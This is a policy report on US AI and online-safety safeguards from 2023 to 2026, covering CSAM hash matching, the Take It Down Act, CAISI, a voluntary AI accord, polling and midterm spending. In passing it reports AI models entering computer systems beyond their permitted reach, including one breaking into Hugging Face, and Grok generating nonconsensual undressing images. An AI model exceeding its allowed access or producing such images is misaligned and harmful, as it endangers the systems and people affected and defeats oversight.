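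Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, has asked the company to keep professional fact-checking alongside Community Notes. *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the board warned that notes alone could lead to real-world harm. Meta is testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries, where fact-checking still continues and the public can't yet see the notes, according to *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026).

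### Matching known images

Companies find most child sexual abuse images by comparing uploads with images investigators have already identified. The best-known tool is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. It converts an image to a standard size, removes the color and records how the brightness changes across a grid. The resulting set of numbers, called a hash, barely changes if someone resizes or lightly edits the picture. Platforms check each upload's hash against a list of hashes from known images and report matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse.

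A match doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the uploader or on a disputed fact, so this enforcement gives neither party much reason to suspect the other. Matching can't recognize new images, and the AI classifiers that look for those make more mistakes. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs of a toddler that his father had taken for a doctor. The police cleared the father, but Google refused to restore his account. The case drew criticism from privacy advocates but didn't become a party issue, which suggests that errors alone don't make a safeguard politically coded.

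Safeguards that aren't politically coded don't always survive either. In 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Security experts warned that governments could use the same system to search for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

Federal law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse images they find but doesn't require them to search. That omission protects prosecutions, because the Fourth Amendment limits government searches. If the government forced a company to search, a defendant could argue that the search needed a warrant. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn* (2025) argues that the FTC created this danger by settling with Pornhub's owner over its failure to block such images. The article predicts that defendants will escape conviction as a result, but that depends on how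 courts treat the settlement. This safeguard may hold up better in court if it stays voluntary.

### The Take It Down Act

Intimate images of adults used to get much less legal protection. The Take It Down Act, sponsored by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, passed the Senate without objection in February 2025. The House approved it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it in May. Melania Trump had campaigned for it.

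The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to provide a way to report such images, and to remove them and any copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Hays Post, *FTC*, 2026). The FTC can seek fines from companies that don't comply. Newsroom America reported that the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, directs victims to a complaint site if a platform misses the deadline.

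Civil-liberties groups raised some of the same objections to this law that conservatives had raised to misinformation rules. A platform has only two days to judge a removal request and little to lose by removing a lawful image, and the act sets no penalty for false requests. These objections persuaded almost nobody in Congress to vote no. Both parties agreed that the images were harmful, and neither expected enforcement to fall mostly on its own supporters.

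The law's supporters gained a prominent example around the end of 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, produced images that undressed real people, including children, at users' request. Techdirt's coverage by Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn describes lawsuits against xAI and arrests of users, some of which followed reports from X itself. Minnesota then banned "nudification" tools, and xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. Masnick, usually a harsh critic of Musk, agreed that Minnesota's ban was too broad. The two sides of this free-speech dispute don't correspond neatly to the two political parties.

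Other protections for children online have drawn support from both parties. Attorneys general from Republican and Democratic states sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users. Meta settled with states in August 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Free Speech Center, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026).

The Take It Down Act could still become politically coded through its enforcement. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". Two weeks later he removed both Democratic members of the FTC, the agency that enforces platforms' duties under the law. If the FTC enforced the law against companies that had offended Trump but not against his allies, Democrats might turn against it, even though nearly all of them had supported it.

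## What happened to US government AI safeguards after January 2025?

Most federal safeguards for advanced AI came from one presidential order, which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The order had given agencies well over a hundred tasks. Many were reports or hiring drives that were finished by the end of 2024, and revoking the order couldn't undo them. On 23 January, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

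The parts that needed continuing work then depended on what else supported them.

| Part of the 2023 order | Support apart from the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | A proposed regulation, never finished | Ended |
| AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements | A Commerce Department decision and voluntary contracts | Renamed in 2025 and 2026, with a narrower mission |
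| Federal risk framework | A law that took effect in January 2021 | Continued, with a plan to delete three topics |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Laws of 2020 and 2022 | Rewritten |

### The reports that ended

The reporting requirement applied directly to AI companies, which had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their finished models from theft, and what they found when testers tried to make the models behave dangerously. It covered any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense.

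The department began collecting this information in early 2024 and proposed a regulation that September to make the reports quarterly. It expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. But it hadn't finished the regulation when Biden left office, so nothing required the reports once the order was revoked. FEMA had completed its flood rule four months before the change of president, and that rule at least was not repealed.

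Compliance took 5,000 hours a year, a trivial burden for these companies. Opponents had other objections, including that Biden was stretching an emergency law to supervise a commercial industry, and that the amount of computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Those are reasonable criticisms of the safeguard itself, but Trump revoked the AI order in the same document as 77 other Biden actions, so it is hard to tell how much they mattered. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations survives in California's 2025 law on frontier models.

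### Rules for the government's own AI

Federal agencies use AI for tasks such as detecting benefit fraud and matching travelers' faces to their passports. Biden's budget office issued rules for these uses in March 2024, and Trump's budget office replaced them on 3 April 2025.

| | March 2024 memo | April 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need extra checks | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | A single "high-impact" category |
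| Before use | Impact assessment, realistic testing, review by staff outside the project | Much the same |
| During use | Monitoring, trained operators, human oversight | Much the same |
| Discrimination | Agencies must look for unfair effects on particular groups and reduce them | No separate duty, but the impact assessment covers civil rights |
| People affected | Notice of harmful decisions, human review, a way to opt out where practicable | Human review and appeal |
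| If a system falls short | Stop using it, unless the agency grants a waiver | The same |
| Deadline for the checks | December 2024 | April 2026 |

Both memos also require a chief AI officer at each major agency and a yearly public list of its AI uses. The 2025 memo is meant to speed up AI adoption and directs agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles, but most of its rules are similar to the old ones.

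The law helps explain this. Congress had told the budget office in 2020 to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and in 2022 it required agencies by law to list their AI uses, so Trump's officials had to issue some kind of memo. Trump himself had ordered the first of those lists in December 2020. The rules also bind the government rather than companies, so no industry was pressing to get rid of them.

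The main losses were the separate duty to prevent discrimination, the notice to people harmed by a decision, and the right to opt out. Discrimination was the most politically coded of these subjects, but losing the notice also weakens the right of appeal that both memos provide, because people who don't know that software helped to deny their claim will find it hard to use that right. Agencies were supposed to have the checks in place by December 2024, but the new memo gave them another year from its own date, so the administration partly suspended the safeguard without abolishing it.

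In July 2025, Trump also issued an order against "woke AI" that required agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality.

### A framework with three topics to delete

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order. Congress had asked for it in a defense law passed over a Trump veto unrelated to AI. The voluntary framework sets out how an organization can assign responsibility for AI risks, identify and measure them, and decide what to do about them. Biden's order called for a companion guide on generative AI, which NIST published in July 2024.

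Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) connects this to a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The three topics take up little of the framework. For example, one of its many recommendations concerns the diversity of the staff who manage AI risks, and another concerns the environmental effects of training a model. An organization could delete both and still use the framework to decide whether a medical chatbot was safe to release.

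The administration proposed to remove the politically coded parts and keep the rest, a much milder response than the one the reporting requirement got. Kraus worried that officials who disliked those topics might come to treat all talk of AI risk with suspicion. That doesn't seem to have happened at NIST. Its main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), got its present title in September 2026 and still lists testing, evaluation, guidelines and standards as the focus of the agency's work.

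### One institute, three names

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to carry out the testing and guidance that Biden's order had assigned to the department. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested a model from each company and published the results.

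Congress had not established the institute by statute. Committees in both chambers approved bills to do so in 2024, but the bills went no further, even though dozens of companies and other organizations had asked Congress to make the institute permanent. In Lewis's data on federal agencies, those created by executive action were about twice as likely to be closed in a given year as those created by law.

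The first director of the US AI Safety Institute left in February 2025. The next month, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that censorship and regulation had been passed off as national security. According to Kraus, the center was also assigned to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

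But the testing continued. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and concentrated on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Later that month, CAISI published an evaluation in which it found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were easier to hijack than American ones.

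The institute therefore survived its first change of name with much of its work intact. It could have been closed, since Lutnick's complaint about censorship resembled the charge against the federal offices working on foreign influence and election rumors, most of which the administration closed that year. But the institute's tests dealt with hacking and weapons rather than with what Americans could post, and the companies it tested wanted it to survive. They probably valued its access to government weapons experts, and they may also have preferred voluntary federal testing to regulation.

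The center was much worse off a year later. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a "tiny" division with $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired. A replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. The center stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

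The institute's budget was small from the start. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, under Biden, so money alone doesn't explain the decline.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The term usually refers to AI that far surpasses human ability, but the order applies it to the whole field. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated since its publication, identifies the order as Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". After the order, CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center had already lost two directors and stopped publishing, so the new name can't have caused either problem.

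It is hard to say how much of the center's work continues. It could be testing as many models as before and passing the results privately to companies and officials. That would still be useful, because a company can fix a flaw that the public never hears about. But published results also let outsiders compare models and check the tester. ABC News contrasts CAISI with the federal highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars and shares the results with the public. If CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders will find it very difficult to judge how much work it still does, and Congress will have less information when it sets the budget.

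### Closer to the president

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center, so the details are uncertain.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes, and they have some reason to worry about the industry's influence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025. Connections like this make people want some distance between a tester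 and the president, though the donation doesn't show that anyone has softened a finding about OpenAI's models.

Others think that closeness to Trump could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. This is a serious argument, because the center has gained little from independence. It has no permanent director, and its budget is tiny compared with those of the companies it tests. Officials who have the president's attention could also get faster cooperation from those companies, and a president who relies on the center's findings has a reason to keep it.

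The benefit may not last beyond this president. An informal arrangement gives the center no legal protection, and a successor can end it without signing anything. It could also make the center look like Trump's own office, and the center's value to the next administration would depend on being seen as neutral. The vaccine advisory committee shows the risk, because the health secretary could replace all its members at once, and CAISI has even less legal protection. A statute that gave the center more money, set a fixed term for its director and required it to publish would address both sides' concerns, but Congress has not passed one.

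### Two sets of promises

By then the administration was paying attention to AI risk again. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, describes Trump's AI orders as running from "clearing barriers in January 2025 to frontier security in 2026". In the months before the September accord, several companies disclosed that their models had got into computer systems they weren't supposed to reach. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases involving Anthropic's Claude models, along with incidents at OpenAI and Meta. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

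On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its text. Biden's White House had obtained similar promises in July 2023, three months before his executive order on AI.

| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
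|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; nine more companies joined by July 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, plus Trump |
| Testing | Company staff and outside experts test models before release | Companies monitor models during training and deployment |
| Main risks named | Biological, chemical and radiological threats, cyberattacks, self-copying models, bias | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
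| Audits | None beyond the outside testing | An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check that controls work |
| Board of directors | No role | An independent committee receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed |
| Government | Companies share information about risks with it | No role in the four layers of control |
| Public reports | On the abilities, limits and safety testing of major new models | None |
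| Other promises | Protect models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made content, study bias and privacy | Meet regularly to update safety standards |
| Enforcement | None | None |
| Future law | Promises last until similar regulations take effect | "It may make sense to codify these steps" |

Five of the six companies had already made the 2023 promises, including Nvidia, which was one of nine companies that joined after the first group. Only xAI was new. Elon Musk founded it in the same month as the original promises, and it is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) points out that the companies were already doing, or had already promised to do, some of what is in the accord.

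The accord goes further than the 2023 promises on checks inside a company. Under those promises, outside experts were supposed to look for dangerous behavior in a model. The 2026 auditor checks whether the company's monitoring and controls are "operating as intended", which could reveal a problem that a test before release would miss. But an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without asking whether they are strict enough, and answering that question would still require a separate test of the model.

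The accord also doesn't define an independent auditor. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could both meet the commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Customers could then mistake a favorable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Her objection is a good one, although she runs Schellman, a firm that sells such audits, and so has a commercial interest in strict standards.

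A board committee could learn about problems that executives would rather not hear about. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before a model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A committee that receives reports directly from auditors might have acted on such a warning. It would have less power at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors.

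Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump argued that companies have enough at stake to behave. "They're really going to be policing each other," he said (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also told reporters that the models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily.

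This argument has some merit, because a company whose model hacks a customer can lose business and face lawsuits, and its engineers know the system better than any regulator. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was meant to leave room for innovation, including in safety. But companies have much less reason to prevent harm that falls on strangers or that nobody can trace to them. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. A company that catches a competitor cutting corners may also cut the same corners rather than report them.

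### Why the promises came back

Trump put his name to an accord containing promises about testing, audits and dangerous capabilities, which he would hardly have done if AI safety had become a purely Democratic cause. The accord is good evidence that these safeguards remained acceptable to him, at least when companies carried them out voluntarily. It also fits Cohen's welfare experiments, in which partisans readily accepted a plan they would otherwise have disliked once their own side supported it.

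The return of the companies' promises is weaker evidence that political coding didn't matter. The hacking incidents, the coming election and requests from AI executives to slow the pace of development all gave Trump reasons to act that he hadn't had in January 2025. Without them, the promises might not have returned. The government also didn't restore the compulsory reports to the Commerce Department. Promises are the form of safeguard that is easiest for a company to drop, and under the new version the companies choose and pay the people who check on them.

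The topics missing from the 2026 accord are harder to interpret. Political coding could explain why it omits bias, discrimination and the labeling of AI-made content, which were all in the 2023 commitments and are close to subjects that many Republicans associate with Democrats. But the accord also omits protecting models from theft and rewarding people who report flaws, which neither party opposes. It is a two-page document written in response to hacking incidents, so it was likely to cover less than the eight commitments of 2023.

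The accord could also become politically coded. Trump signed it personally, compared it to a constitution, and issued it on the day he changed the government's term for AI. A Democratic successor might want to drop the vocabulary but keep the audits, much as Trump's officials proposed removing three topics from the risk framework and keeping the rest.

### The first deadlines

In September the accord had no dates. Trump said he might appoint a board of about ten people to watch over AI safety. By December he had instead created a task force of officials called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House announced a timetable that evening, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

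By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and publish a plan for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is looser. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

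These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which mostly had none. By February, anyone will be able to ask a company who its auditor is and whether its board committee has met. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry group in July 2023, days after promising Biden's White House to create or join a body to develop shared safety standards. The group needed no federal order or budget, so the change of president did not threaten it as it did the AI Safety Institute.

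However, the timetable carries no penalties, and Stan notes that it sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. It also doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' findings. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, hold one board meeting in January, and meet every deadline before the auditor had examined any models.

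## Is AI safety becoming a party issue?

Most Republican and Democratic voters want more government oversight of AI. Party leaders in Washington disagree more, but the largest donors on each side of the argument support candidates from both parties. If Bawn and colleagues are right that politicians follow organized groups and voters later follow politicians, the agreement among voters could disappear once the parties take clearer positions.

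### What voters want

Support for oversight is almost as high among Republicans as among Democrats. *Common Ground 2026*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a national survey of 2,509 adults from February 2026 and surveys of 19,564 adults in competitive states and districts from May and June. The researchers explain each proposal before asking for an opinion. In every state and district surveyed, at least 66 percent of Republicans wanted a new federal agency for AI. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group, on whether the government should review the most advanced models before their wide release.

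Other polls asked about danger and speed. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes a September Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, which compared 2024 Kamala Harris and Donald Trump voters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July, and *Trump and AI* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters surveyed in mid-September.

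| View | Source | Democrats (or Harris voters) | Republicans (or Trump voters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that makes critical decisions should have to pass a government test | Program for Public Consultation | 82% | 78% |
| The government should create an agency to monitor and regulate AI | Program for Public Consultation | 85% | 79% |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% |
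| There is at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Landymore | 70% | 60% |
| The most advanced models should go through a formal review before wide release | Miami Herald | 76% | 64% |
| AI is now so advanced that development should pause | Landymore | 58% | 44% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 80% | 58% |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow | 76% | 54% |

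Seventy-eight percent of Republicans supported a government test for AI that decides insurance claims, loans or job applications. The test would check that these programs follow regulations, protect data and have no unintended biases. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes it more broadly, as a test to ensure that AI models are safe, but the poll question didn't cover hacking or biological weapons.

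The AI Policy Institute's question comes closer to those risks, and fewer Republicans said yes. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports another poll, in which 71 percent of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17 percent voluntary testing and 12 percent no testing before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which commissioned that poll, campaigns for AI regulation, so its wording may have increased support for mandatory testing.

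Trump voters are nearly as worried about catastrophe as Harris voters, but less willing to slow AI development. Even so, slightly more of them wanted a pause than wanted to keep building powerful AI, by 44 to 40 percent. Competition with China explains some of the difference between the parties. In the Politico poll, respondents were split on whether to slow down if the country might fall behind, and Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to consider competition with China highly important (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

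An international agreement would ease the worry about slowing AI development alone. In the Maryland survey, 82 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans supported a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. Many Republicans may therefore accept slowing down if other countries do too. The survey supports this only loosely, because a treaty to regulate AI need not slow it down, and respondents received more information than people in an ordinary poll do.

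In polls like these, pollsters rarely tell respondents which party supports a proposal, so the results can't show how voters would react if they knew. Liberal students in Cohen's study preferred a generous welfare plan until party labels reversed their choice. Something similar could happen with AI, because many Republicans have no firm opinion of Trump's AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 percent weren't sure.

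So far, Republican voters haven't simply followed Trump, who promotes building data centers, which house the computers that run AI. Between early spring and summer 2026, the share of Republicans who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 39 to 54 percent, and the share of Democrats rose from 57 to 69 percent, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The parties moved in the same direction, whereas they moved apart on misinformation between 2018 and 2021. The share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI also rose, from 53 to 58 percent, but that change is within the margin of error for a group of about 500.

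Views on AI safety may not split along left–right lines outside the United States either. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that left–right ideology did not affect whether people preferred rules that favored safety or innovation. This result combines all seven countries, so it could hide a divide within the United States.

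### Where elected officials stand

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading AI companies to slow down together. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes how politicians responded. Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said the dangers wouldn't happen. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, rejected an emergency moratorium and warned Congress against writing rules for something it didn't understand. But he said he would call a vote if he had a solution, and wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the companies to meet. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, said companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down.

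Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee with the power to demand evidence. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to submit its models to federal safety reviews.

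Several Republicans broke with Trump. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating whether AI threatened human existence. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that AI development must slow down. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Thune's involvement suggests that AI testing has not become a Democratic cause.

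Most members of Congress are also closer together than their leaders' statements suggest. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used votes and public statements to score every member from 1 (most skeptical of AI) to 5 (most enthusiastic). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These averages can hide divisions within each party. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two rival alliances that cross party lines. In one, progressive Democrats and populist Republicans want to restrain the large technology companies, while in the other, more business-friendly members of both parties want faster AI adoption.

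Trump's position is narrower than his September remarks suggest, since he signed the voluntary accord with AI companies two weeks later. He seems to object mainly to binding rules. In November, Amodei proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit.

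That charge is older than Amodei's plan. The AI Safety Newsletter reported in 2024 that JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, had accused large technology companies of exaggerating AI's risks to win rules that would stifle competition. The concern is reasonable, because a rich company can afford tests that a small rival can't. It doesn't necessarily show political coding, since someone who distrusts large companies could say the same about either party's bill, and many progressive Democrats distrust the same companies.

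Parties can also take positions in reaction to each other. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) describes how congressional Democrats demanded that DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, stop using AI, while saying that they supported lawful uses of AI in government. Both parties may have more occasions to react this way in the next Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. If he vetoed a testing law that most Democrats supported, Republican voters would have a much clearer cue about their party's position than they have now.

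### Super PACs and the midterms

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million spent by super PACs focused on AI. Groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stronger safeguards or less industry power spent $44.4 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a different tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

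| Network | Main backers | Aim | General-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding safety rules for the leading AI companies | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
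| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI-industry money a political liability | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Leading the Future and Public First each have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Their dispute doesn't follow party lines, and in Florida's 25th district the expected party alignment was reversed. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer.

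According to Gage, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together want Democrats to be known as the party that stands up to the AI industry, so political coding is part of their plan. A former member of Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Anthropic's money may also come to look partisan, even though it supports both parties, because the company has been in a public dispute with Trump's Pentagon.

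Other factors explain the midterm results at least as well as voters' views on AI do. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group that mostly opposed Republicans was likely to do well whatever its message. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claimed eleven defeats between them, but both counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Of the ten candidates they opposed who lost, nine were Republicans.

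Public First offers a better test because the same donors supported Democrats and Republicans over the same issue. The Democrats it backed won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, while four of its Republicans lost in Texas, Alabama and Florida. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the main Republican exception. The candidates' party predicted the results much better than their position on AI did, though the districts differed in other ways too.

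A super PAC's success rate can mislead too, because a group can improve its record by giving small sums to candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that boasted of winning 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side supported by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

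The most expensive election contest over AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

When an NBC exit poll asked how much AI and data centers had influenced people's choices, 56 percent called the influence crucial or major. But people are often poor judges of what influenced them, and the question combined the two subjects. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat the Republican senator Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline", but her advertisements also attacked Graham over living costs and loyalty to Trump.

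Local ballot measures are easier to interpret because people vote on one subject without choosing a party. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, including almost 20 in Ohio, which Trump won in 2024. These results suggest that opposition to data centers crosses party lines. They are little evidence of how people view model testing, because someone can vote against a data center over noise or electricity bills and have no opinion on whether AI could help build a weapon.

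The elections may still affect the politics of AI safety by removing some of its Republican supporters. Rogers, who had called for a slowdown, lost even though a separate pro-AI group had spent about $1 million to help him. Most of the Republicans Public First supported won't be in the next Congress either.

### One term for two arguments

"AI safety" can mean keeping an AI system under human control or stopping it from helping someone make a weapon. It can also mean stopping a chatbot from producing slurs, discriminating or spreading falsehoods. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* traces the phrase's history. Researchers first used it for catastrophic risks. As employers, lenders and the police adopted AI, ethics specialists drew attention to bias, and after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies added "guardrails" to limit offensive or false answers.

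Companies can train a model to refuse requests for bioweapon instructions in much the same way as they train it to refuse requests for racist jokes. But judging whether an answer is offensive or biased is more political than judging whether a recipe for nerve gas is dangerous. In early 2024, Google's image generator depicted America's founders as people of color, apparently because the company had tried to make its pictures more diverse. Many conservatives saw this as proof that guardrails imposed a left-wing worldview.

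Trump turned that complaint into policy in July 2025 with *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on the language models that agencies buy. The order requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and it cites the pictures of the founders as an example of what had gone wrong. Trump described diversity, equity and inclusion as "an existential threat to reliable AI". This made it easier to present any company's safety training as a way of covertly putting politics into its products.

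Trump's officials treated the two subjects differently, however. The AI Action Plan they released the same day recommended that the government test advanced models for national-security risks. Elon Musk has treated them differently too. In 2024 he attacked guardrails as a product of the "woke mind virus", but in September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

Even bias isn't always politically coded. In the Maryland survey, 78 percent of Republicans supported a government test intended partly to prevent "unintended biases". They might have answered differently if the question had mentioned diversity programs or a Democratic sponsor. The confusion over terms probably matters most to people who hear only the phrase "AI safety" and have to guess which kind it means.

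### Whether to avoid the parties

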